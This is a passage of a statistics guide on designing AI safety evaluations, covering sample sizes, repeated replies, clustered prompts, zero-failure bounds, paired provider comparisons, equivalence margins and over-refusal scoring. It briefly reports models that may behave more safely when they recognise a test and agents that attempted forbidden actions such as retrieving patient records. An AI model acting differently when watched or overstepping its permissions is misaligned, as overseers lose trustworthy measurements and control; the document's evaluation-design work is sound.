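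Some testers remove the variation between replies by setting a model's temperature to zero, which stops it from picking its words at random. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. Suppose that at temperature zero, system D always gives its more likely response, which is to refuse. The tester would report a failure rate of 0%, although ordinary users would still get harmful help one time in five.

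Very high temperatures change behaviour too. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined prompts that the small model Qwen2.5-7B refused at temperature zero. At temperature 2, 43% of its replies departed from the original wording within the first four tokens (words or pieces of words), and about half of those no longer began like a refusal. It is best to test the setting that users get, unless there is a reason to study another.

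### How often the same request gets a different answer

Within-prompt variance depends on how consistently systems refuse the same prompt. In Larsen's experiment, 18% to 28% of prompts received mixed labels across replies from four temperatures. With five replies to each prompt at temperature one alone, the share was 13% to 24%, compared with 5% to 12% at temperature zero.

More than half of this inconsistency was between refusal and partial help. The average share of inconsistent prompts fell from 25% to 11% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, and to 18% when Larsen counted it as compliance. Some of the inconsistency also came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same reply all five times to 154 prompts at temperature zero, but for 9 of these prompts the judge gave the identical replies different labels.

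The share of prompts that flip also grows with the number of replies collected per prompt. A prompt that the model helps with 5% of the time will show mixed results in about 23% of sets of five replies and 64% of sets of twenty. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both collected the same number of replies per prompt.

Larsen argues that testing each prompt once is not enough. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but 90.3% at temperature one. Larsen recommends at least three replies to each prompt, and majority voting for important decisions.

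This is good advice for deciding whether a system refuses a particular prompt. It matters less for an average rate, because the errors in single replies go in both directions and cancel out on average. In the example with a true rate of 10%, one reply to each of 100 prompts gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 2.4 for ten replies to each. Majority voting over many replies would bias the estimate, because the 15 prompts that draw help 40% of the time would count as refusals and the rate would come out at 4% instead of 10%.

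Larsen's models were small, but Jordan tested six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at their default settings. Whenever a model refused a prompt from a pool of harmless and controversial requests, Jordan sent it the same prompt four more times. The share of prompts that a model both refused and answered ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Those shares depend heavily on how the tester handles replies that the two judges labelled differently. The share for GPT-5.6 sol ranged from 1.1% to 29.1% under different reasonable rules for handling them, and the most permissive rule put all six models between 22% and 35%. Jordan therefore advises against ranking the models by these figures. The figures do show that production systems sometimes change their answers, though mostly on borderline requests. Refusals of plainly dangerous requests may well be more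 consistent.

### Prompts that resemble one another

Near-identical prompts cause the same problem as repeated replies. If a list contains families of m similar prompts, and the system tends to treat each family's prompts alike, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation within a family. This matters for sets such as AdvBench, where almost half the prompts closely resemble another prompt.

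The standard correction is the clustered standard error. It starts from the ordinary variance and adds, for every pair of prompts in the same family, the product of their differences from the overall average. If the members of a family tend to succeed or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller tried this with Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only about 10%.

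Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many samples from the same pool of school mathematics problems. The problems came from templates, each with many variants, and a small mathematics model answered them. When each sample had 100 problems from 100 templates, the model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from sample to sample. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. Results on variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave only as much information as about 13 independent problems.

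The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide instead of widening to reflect this, and its coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contained the whole pool's score, fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in clustered standard errors for small tests. In their simulations, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters directly had the right coverage at every sample size.

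Qiu had more success estimating the correlation in advance from other questions and using it to widen the ordinary interval, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. A tester of refusals could do something similar with results from earlier models, but the correlation has to come from similar material. On a programming test, tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random. Both tests measure ability, and the correlation within families of harmful prompts could fall anywhere between the values for these two tests.

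These intervals are easy to calculate. The free Python library described in *evalci* (2026) computes them from a table of results for each question, including repeated replies. The table has to record which replies share a prompt and which prompts share a template, or no later analysis can make the correction.

### A test with no failures

When a system refuses every prompt, its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

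upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three. For 0 failures in 10 prompts, the exact limit is 26%, and for 0 in 520 it is 0.57%, or about one in 174. These limits are lower than the Clopper-Pearson figures in the earlier table because that table uses two-sided intervals, with 2.5% at each end.

Kaur used this arithmetic to interpret a clean test result. The table gives the chance that a system with a given true failure rate passes a test with no failures, which Kaur calls false certification.

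| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A system that fails once in 100 requests would almost certainly fail at least once in AdvBench's 520 prompts, while one that fails once in 10,000 would almost certainly pass. The chance that a system which passed is unsafe also depends on how likely it was to be unsafe before the test.

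Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind about whether a system's failure rate is p or p/2, where p/2 counts as acceptable. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of p/2 by [(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n. The table gives the number of prompts needed for each strength of claim.

| What a clean result must achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
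|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification under 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one needs the last row. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical limit. Within that limit, no clean test could even double the odds for a failure rate below about 0.0014%. For very serious harms that are this rare, which might include help with biological weapons, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger prompt sets.

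Kaur disagrees that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and the numbers support Kaur for failure rates around 1%. But "safer" here only means having half the failure rate, so a tenfold shift at p = 1% favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%. The calculation also assumes that the judge makes no errors and that the prompts are independent.

If all 520 AdvBench prompts are independent, they meet the first three thresholds in the 1% column. For modest clustering, with a correlation of 0.1 within families of prompts, Kaur gives a design effect of 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25. These would reduce AdvBench to about 274 and 153 effective prompts, respectively, which would meet only the first threshold. Kaur treats substituting effective prompt counts in this way as approximate, and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the final figure.

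### When one failure counts for more than a clean result

A single failure in a long test can be evidence that a system's failure rate is low. A system with a failure rate of 1% should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so seeing only one failure favours a lower rate. Kaur compares the evidence from no failures with the evidence from exactly one, again taking half the rate as the safer possibility. The table gives Kaur's figures for 520 prompts as shifts in the odds.

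| Failure rate under suspicion | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times towards safer | 6.8 times towards safer |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times towards safer | 1.8 times towards safer |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards safer | 1.5 times towards less safe |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards safer | 1.9 times towards less safe |

When the suspected rate is about 0.27%, one failure favours neither possibility. It favours the safer possibility if the suspected rate is higher, and the less safe one if it is lower. At about 0.13%, one failure and no failures are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. Doubling the number of prompts halves both rates.

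A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the system can give such help, as the GAO's investigators showed for four platforms. Passing every prompt on a list is only weak evidence that a system can't, because a system that rarely fails would probably pass too.

Kaur extends the calculation to attack campaigns, in which a person or program keeps adapting its approach. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is acceptable become nine times higher (0.9/0.1). Shifting the odds that much with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a suspected failure rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure makes the odds only 1.5 times higher. The figures are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on its success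 rate against acceptable systems as well as unsafe ones.

When an expert chooses each message after reading the last reply, the whole campaign is one observation, even if it contains 100 messages. The tester also needs to run such campaigns on a system known to be unsafe, as a positive control, to find out how often they succeed. Kaur adds that even this may overstate the evidence if the system under test recognises the test and behaves more safely than usual.

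### Eight test suites and one published result

Kaur then examined eight existing test suites by simulating comparisons between a system that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time. Power is the probability that a test detects such a difference. The table shows the results for four of the suites, with a quick check using the normal approximation.

| Suite | Prompts | Power in Kaur's simulation | Power by normal approximation |
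|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 16% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 24% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59% |

None of the eight reached 80% power, the conventional target. Reaching it would take about 3,700 prompts per system. At a failure rate of 8%, four of the eight reached the target. The simulation used 8,000 runs for each setting and a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a two-sided test would have had less power.

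Comparing two systems takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one system's rate. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to give a system with a 1% rate less than a 5% chance of being falsely certified, but none has enough to reliably distinguish a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate.

For this audit, Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates. The suites also measure different behaviours. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test for over-refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges both points and says the results do not rank the suites by quality.

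A 2023 result for Claude 2 shows why the unit of observation needs to be stated. Anthropic's model card reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts, or 1.2%. Kaur gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, and Wilson's method gives 0.48% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic had collected five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the four cases are prompts, not individual replies. A user receives one reply at a time, so the share of harmful replies would be closer to what the user experiences. The model card did not report that share, though it did report that about half the replies were affected in one of the four cases. If each flagged prompt had between one and five harmful replies and the other prompts had none, the rate per reply was between 0.24% (4 of 1,640) and 1.2% (20 of 1,640).

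Kaur looked for similar details in nine technical documents from leading AI companies. Only one rate of harmful replies was reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly results were correlated within a group of replies or prompts, so a reader could not work out the effective sample size.

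## How many prompts a comparison of providers needs

Telling two providers apart takes more prompts than measuring one, because the gap between two rates includes the sampling error of both. The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the gap, how often each system gives harmful help (a "failure" from here on), and whether both systems receive the same prompts.

### Two rates measured separately

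Let A's true failure rate be p1 and B's be p2, and give each system its own list of n independent prompts. The standard error of the measured gap is:

√[p1(1 − p1)/n + p2(1 − p2)/n]

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, the measured one would fall short half the time. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

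n per system = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The table uses unrounded values of 1.96 and 0.84.

| True failure rates | Prompts per system | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 193 and 154 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 43 and 22 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 | 46 and 23 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,670 | 47 and 23 |

Large gaps between rates take fewer prompts to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap. About 36 prompts per system are enough to distinguish a 50% rate from a 20% rate. Distinguishing 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 per system, roughly four times as many as distinguishing 50% from 40%.

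Safer systems need more prompts because failures carry most of the information and safe systems produce few of them. In the last three rows, one system fails half as often as the other, and the tester needs to see roughly 45 failures from the worse system each time. At a 10% failure rate that takes a few hundred prompts, and at 1% it takes several thousand. (Kaur's figure of about 3,700 for the last row is lower because it assumes a one-sided test.)

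Pressure can reduce the number of prompts needed by raising the failure rates. If A had a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at every prompt and B had a 0.5% chance, ten attempts per prompt would raise their rates to about 9.6% and 4.9%, and about 480 prompts would be enough to tell them apart. The tester would still have to collect about 4,800 replies from each system, and would be measuring how often a persistent user succeeds rather than how often a single request does.

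### Giving both systems the same prompts

A paired comparison, in which both systems receive the same prompts, often needs fewer of them. Here are invented results for 200 shared prompts.

| | B failed | B did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| A failed | 9 | 11 |
| A did not fail | 1 | 179 |

A failed on 20 of the 200 prompts (10%) and B on 10 (5%). McNemar's test ignores the 188 prompts on which the two systems had the same result, because they don't help show which is safer. On the other 12, A alone failed 11 times and B alone failed once. If the systems were equally safe, each disagreement would be as likely to count against one as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.6% of the time. The tester can therefore report a difference at the 5% level. If the same two rates had come from separate lists of 200 prompts, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of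 the time, and the tester could not have reported a difference at that level.

The number of shared prompts depends on D, the share of prompts on which the systems disagree, and δ, the gap between their rates:

n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − δ²)]² / δ²

The next table applies this to true failure rates of 10% for A and 5% for B, first assuming that A fails on every prompt where B fails, and then assuming that the two systems fail independently.

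| Per 1,000 prompts | B's failures all shared | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 50 | 5 |
| Only A fails | 50 | 95 |
| Only B fails | 0 | 45 |
| Neither fails | 900 | 855 |
| Disagreement (D) | 5% | 14% |
| Shared prompts needed | about 154 | about 437 |

Pairing saves nearly two-thirds of the prompts in the first case and nothing in the second.

The estimate of 154 prompts is slightly too low, because the formula relies on a normal approximation and 154 prompts would produce only about eight disagreements. An exact version of McNemar's test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to report a difference. The chance of getting at least six from 154 prompts is 79%, and 157 prompts would bring it just above 80%. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) used 60 tasks for each comparison of AI agents, so with a minimum of six disagreements, only a gap of at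 least 10 points could reach significance. A test of that size would detect a true improvement of three points less than 1% of the time.

Kotawala (2026) measured the saving from pairing in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, using real results from five small open-weight models. Across 40 comparisons on tests of knowledge and reasoning, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. The saving could be smaller for refusals, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, while two providers' safeguards may miss quite different prompts.

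Users of common sample-size calculators often take the number for two separate groups and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the systems' results. Kotawala also found that this gives half the right answer with three of the five formulas and programs examined. For rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the result is 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

The smallest difference a prompt set can detect depends on D, so it varies from one pair of providers to another. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from tests of video understanding, where a 3.0-point gain between two systems that rarely disagreed was better evidence of a real difference than a 3.5-point gain between two that disagreed often.

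Comparing conditional override rates takes a longer list of prompts, because only those that both systems refused at first count. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) compares two versions of a model this way. If two systems refuse the same 80% of a list, a comparison that needs 437 shared refusals takes about 550 prompts.

### Related prompts, repeated replies and judge errors

These formulas assume independent prompts. If the list contains families of similar prompts, the tester multiplies the required number of prompts by the design effect introduced earlier. In a paired comparison, the design effect depends on how strongly the differences between the two systems' results are correlated within a family. A topic on which only one system is weak raises this correlation, but prompts that are hard for both systems in the same way do not.

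Kotawala calculated how many questions are needed to compare the ten best models on a version of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect that gap. But most of the gap came from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains.

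Whether to make that correction depends on the claim. If the 14 subjects represent a much wider range, a gap that comes from a few of them is weak evidence of a general difference. If a buyer cares about exactly those subjects in fixed proportions, the choice of subjects adds no uncertainty. The same applies to a refusal test with a fixed list of harm categories.

Repeated replies help more in a paired comparison than they do in measuring one rate. With k replies to each prompt from each system, the variance of the measured gap is:

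[variance of the gap between prompts + (A's within-prompt variance + B's within-prompt variance)/k] / n

System A is the earlier system with a rate of 10%, which always helps with 4 of every 100 prompts and sometimes helps with another 15. System B is half as likely as A to help with each prompt, so its rate is 5%. The between-prompt part of the variance is then only 0.0135, while the two within-prompt variances add up to 0.07.

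| Replies per prompt from each system | Prompts needed | Total replies from each system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 263 | 263 |
| 5 | 87 | 435 |
| 10 | 65 | 650 |

Collecting five replies per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed by two-thirds. Pairing has already removed much of the variation between prompts, so most of the remaining noise comes from randomness in individual replies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar example from Miller, in which more replies per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

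New prompts still give more information per reply, so the choice comes down to cost. The cheapest number of replies per prompt is roughly:

k = √[(cost of a prompt / cost of one reply from each system) × (within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance)]

If writing and checking a prompt costs five times as much as collecting and judging one reply from each system, k in this example is √(5 × 0.07/0.0135), or about 5.

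With a short list of prompts, the result can also depend heavily on a few of them, even if each gets many replies. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared refusals under two conditions on 52 prompts, with 50 replies to each, and found a gap of 21.9 points. Without the 21 prompts that contributed most to it, the gap was 4.6 points. Removing the most influential prompts is bound to shrink a gap, and the smaller gap was still statistically significant, but a different set of 52 prompts could have given a very different figure.

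In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), the original calculation treated repeated runs of the same programming tasks as independent. The experiment included 13 runs of each of 36 tasks. The design effect reached 12.4 for some outcomes, so for those outcomes 13 runs of a task provided little more information than one. For one model, the smallest detectable difference in a later comparison was 34.9 points.

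Judge errors can matter even more when failures are rare. The judge from the earlier example misses 5% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Its false alarms add enough noise that telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 19,000 prompts per system instead of about 4,670. If people check every flagged reply, only about 265 in all, and discard the false alarms, the number falls back to about 4,900. At failure rates of 10% and 5%, the same judge raises the requirement from 432 to about 590. These figures assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate on both systems.

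### Planning from a pilot

Testers rarely know D or the failure rates in advance, so they usually run a small pilot. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether models behave differently depending on whether a request is described as part of a safety evaluation, as coming from a live user, or in neutral terms. Their pilot used 20 items, each in two wordings, with seven replies per wording. They used the results for one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, to calculate how many trials a full study would need.

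| Comparison | Disagreement | Gap (points) | Trials for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, evaluation and neutral | 18.2% | 11.8 | 103 |
| Refusal, live user and neutral | 19.6% | 7.5 | 274 |
| Refusal, evaluation and live user | 20.7% | 4.3 | 884 |
| Harmful help, evaluation and live user | 7.1% | 3.6 | 439 |

The first three comparisons have similar disagreement rates, but the third needs more than eight times as many trials as the first because its gap is much smaller. Burnat and Davidson planned for 480 items and say they will either add more for the third comparison or treat its result as only suggestive.

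Planning around a gap from a pilot this small is risky. One of the 20 items produced 29 of the model's 48 harmful replies, so a pilot without that item could have given a very different forecast. If the true gap is half the one in the pilot, the full study needs about four times as many trials. The table also counts trials rather than items, and several trials on the same item are not independent.

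A safer method is to take only the disagreement rate, D, from the pilot and to set the gap at a difference that would change someone's decision. The pilot's estimate of D is uncertain too. If two systems disagree on 5 of 50 prompts, the 95% interval for D runs from about 4% to 21%. The number of prompts needed is roughly proportional to D, so a study planned for 10% could be half as large as it should be. The tester can instead use a value from the upper part of the interval, or the sum of the two expected failure rates, which is the most the systems can disagree at those rates.

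### Ten providers make 45 pairs

K systems form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten systems and 666 for 37. If all ten systems were equally safe, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* applied it to ten safety filters tested on the same 1,445 prompts. Ten filters form 45 pairs, so the threshold was 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. The top two filters had accuracies of 85.3% and 82.8%. Their 95% intervals overlapped, but the difference was significant at the stricter threshold under McNemar's test. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two systems are equally good, especially when they answered the same prompts.

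For 45 comparisons, the correction multiplies the number of prompts by about 2.14. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 5% would take about 926 prompts per system instead of 432. If the tester decides in advance to compare nine providers only with a tenth, it would take about 719 prompts per system. Holm's method is slightly less strict. The tester compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the systems were equally safe) with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

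A tester can also begin by testing whether the systems differ at all. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three or more systems on the same prompts, and *RefusalBench* (2026) uses it to compare refusals by successive versions of Claude Opus. A significant result means at least one version differs from the others, but it doesn't show which one.

Rankings are less certain than they look because equally safe systems can get different measured failure rates by chance. If ten systems each had a true failure rate of 5% and each received its own 500 prompts, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by about 3 percentage points on average. To show this uncertainty, testers can resample the prompts several thousand times, rank the systems each time, and publish each provider's usual range of ranks.

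Even very large tests can be too small to reliably separate models ranked next to each other. In the MMLU-Pro comparison, Kotawala found that 12,032 questions were too few for 80% power on four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models, or six of the nine after allowing for subjects. Kotawala suggests publishing the number of prompts in the test divided by the number needed to detect the observed gap. On another test, two models differed by 0.46 points with a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, but the test had only about half the prompts needed. If 0.46 points were the true gap, a repeat of the test would find a significant difference only about half the time.

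Claims about single categories need their own sample-size calculation. Dividing 432 prompts equally among nine categories leaves 48 in each, enough to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of about 33%. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compared refusals of the same 100 prompts in English and Somali, therefore treats its category results as exploratory.

It takes even more prompts to show that a gap is larger in one category than in another. If a list is split equally between cyberattacks and self-harm, detecting a 5-point difference between the two gaps takes about four times as many prompts as detecting a 5-point gap over the whole list. A significant gap on self-harm and a non-significant one on cyberattacks do not show that the gaps differ.

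### Stopping early and choosing the analysis afterwards

A tester who checks the results as they come in and stops at the first significant difference will report too many differences. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, two equally safe systems would appear different about 14% of the time.

The tester can fix the number of prompts in advance, or plan a few checks with a stricter threshold at each. Public rankings that keep adding results have no planned end, so they need a method that stays valid whenever someone checks the results. For the MMLU-Pro comparison, Kotawala found that such a method multiplied the number of questions needed by 2.15.

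Choosing the analysis after seeing the results creates a similar problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models from six providers, both on their own and inside scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to complete one task. Before collecting the data, Gringras listed 29 choices that could affect the analysis, such as which models to include and how to treat unreadable answers. Gringras then reported results under many combinations of these choices.

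The main analysis found that safety fell by 0.8 points with a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. But 74% of 384 exploratory analyses found a significant improvement, so a researcher who chose an analysis after seeing the results could have published either finding. Scoring refusals by keywords instead of with a language model would also have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

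Before seeing any results, a tester comparing providers should therefore decide what counts as a failure, how to weight the categories, how to handle empty replies and which test to use.

### When two systems look the same

If a test finds no significant difference between two systems, they may be equally safe or the test may be too small to detect a difference. If system A fails on 4 of 100 prompts and system B on 2 of 100, the gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +7. The result is compatible with no difference, but also with A failing 7 points more often.

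To show that two systems are about equally safe, the tester first has to say how large a difference would be too small to matter. This is the equivalence margin. *Superiority and non-inferiority*, on clinical trials, argues that it should be the same smallest important difference that researchers use when planning to detect a gap. The usual method, called two one-sided tests, declares equivalence if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin. For shared prompts and a margin of m, the number needed for 80% power when the true rates are equal is about:

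n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × D / m²

If two systems disagree on 14% of prompts, it takes about 480 prompts to show that their rates are within 5 points of each other, about 3,000 for 2 points, and about 12,000 for 1 point. The margin also has to be small relative to the failure rates. Two systems that fail 1% and 2% of the time are within 2 points of each other, although one is twice as likely to give harmful help. If two systems each fail 1% of the time, independently, it takes about 6,800 shared prompts to show that they are within half a point of each other.

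*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and found that none had stated a margin in advance. The paper also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems, with nearly as many disagreements in one direction as in the other. Two providers could likewise have the same refusal rate while failing on different requests.

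Singh calculates that it would take 2,730 problems to show that the two versions are within 2 points of each other. That is too few for the intended 80% power, because the formula uses 0.84 where it should use 1.28. The interval has to stay inside both ends of the margin, so the 20% chance of missing equivalence is split into 10% at each end, which the formula in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* accounts for. With 2,730 problems, the test would have only a 60% chance of showing equivalence even if the versions were equally accurate. Reaching 80% would take about 3,780 problems.

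A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. One scaffold that Gringras tested lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance.

Some studies calculate the margin from their own data, using the smallest one their results would satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this but warns that such a margin rules out larger differences without showing that the remaining difference is unimportant. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) instead sets a margin of 5 points for all 28 pairs among eight models, explains why a smaller difference would hardly affect the choice of a model, and also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

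### What published studies could detect

Reporting the smallest difference a study could detect helps readers interpret its null results. Gringras puts this difference at about 5.8 percentage points for a single model, scaffold and benchmark, based on 500 cases and a 90% safety rate.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether six models, working as agents with access to software tools, would attempt forbidden actions such as retrieving patient records. Each model faced seven attack scenarios in each of six fields, in two wordings, with three runs of each, for a total of 252 observations per condition. Cartagena and Teixeira calculated that this sample would detect differences of 10 to 13 percentage points with 80% power. With a starting rate of 30%, the formula for separate rates gives a detectable difference of about 12 points.

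The study mainly compared system prompts within each model, rather than comparing providers. The share of runs with no forbidden action differed by 21 to 57 percentage points between the best and worst of three system prompts, depending on the model, far more than the study needed to detect. Of 18 planned comparisons between system prompts, 16 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Software that blocked forbidden actions did not significantly change how often any model attempted them, and the largest difference was 4.5 points. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude only that they could not detect a deterrent effect with this sample, since they would probably have missed a real effect of that size.

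The figure of 10 to 13 points is correct only if the three runs of each scenario are independent, and the paper acknowledges that they are not. If the three runs always gave the same result, the study would have only 84 separate observations per condition, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 21 points. As a check, Cartagena and Teixeira repeated the analysis many times with one randomly chosen run of each scenario, and 13 of the 16 significant comparisons stayed significant every time. Every condition used the same scenarios, but their test did not take this into account. A paired test might have detected smaller differences.

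Under the study's neutral system prompt, with about 750 runs per model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden action in 80% of runs, compared with 33% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 31% for GPT-5.2 and 30% for Kimi K2.5. Even if all the runs were independent, the smallest detectable difference would be about 7 points, so a sample of this size is enough to separate Claude from the other three models but not to rank those three.

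### A worked design

A school district choosing between two providers' chat assistants might want to know which is more likely to give harmful help to a student who keeps asking after a refusal.

The testers first define what the test will measure. They use the education version of each product with its normal settings. They choose four categories (self-harm, harassment, drugs and weapons) and weight them equally. Each conversation has the original request and three scripted follow-ups, and counts as a failure if the assistant gives harmful help at any turn. The testers will measure the gap between the two products' final compliance rates. The district decides that only a gap of at least 5 points would affect its choice.

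The testers next run a pilot with 60 requests that they will not use again. One assistant fails on 6 and the other on 3, and their results differ on 7. The estimated failure rates are therefore about 10% and 5%, although both figures are very rough. At those rates, the results can differ on at most 15% of requests, so the testers plan for 15%.

Good requests take time to write, so the testers will use three wordings of each. They assume that the difference between the assistants has a correlation of 0.2 across wordings of the same request, which gives a design effect of 1.4. A language model will judge the conversations, and people will check every one that it flags. The testers expect the model to miss 5% of failures for each assistant, and they expect to lose 3% of conversations to technical errors.

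| Step | Prompts |
|---|---|
| 5-point gap, 15% disagreement, 80% power | 469 |
| Three wordings of each request (× 1.4) | 657 |
| Judge misses 5% of failures (÷ 0.95) | 692 |
| Technical errors (÷ 0.97) | 714 |
| Rounded up to fill four equal categories | 720 |

The final list has 240 requests, each written in three wordings, with 60 requests per category. Each assistant receives all 720 prompts once, for a total of 1,440 conversations. With one wording per request, 509 prompts would have been enough, but the testers would have had to write 509 separate requests instead of 240.

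McNemar's test would treat the three wordings of each request as independent, so the testers plan instead to average the difference between the assistants over the three wordings, then resample whole requests to get a 95% interval for the gap. They write down this plan and the rule for empty replies before the test, and don't look at the results until all the conversations are finished.

If the two assistants are equally safe, this design has about a 75% chance of showing that their rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. Within one category, it can detect a difference such as 17% versus 5%, so it is unlikely to show the district which assistant is better on self-harm alone. Comparing every pair among ten providers would take about 1,500 prompts.

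The weakest assumption is the correlation of 0.2. If it is actually 0.5, the testers would need about 1,020 prompts to reliably detect a gap of 5 points. With the 720 they have, the smallest gap they could reliably detect would be about 6 points.

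## Counting refusals of harmless requests as well

A system that refuses everything scores 100% on harmful requests, so a fair comparison also needs a list of harmless requests and a way to combine the two results.

The second list matters because systems that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a test of 32 models in which safety and over-refusal had a rank correlation of 0.89. A correlation of 1 would mean both measures put the models in the same order.

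### Two rates and one score

Each reply in such a test falls into one of four groups.

| | System refuses | System answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Correct refusal | Missed refusal |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal | Correct answer |

Youden's J, a score from medical testing, combines the two rows:

J = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

A perfect system has a J of 1. A system that refuses everything has a J of 0 (1 − 1), and so does one that refuses nothing or decides by tossing a coin. A negative J means the system refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

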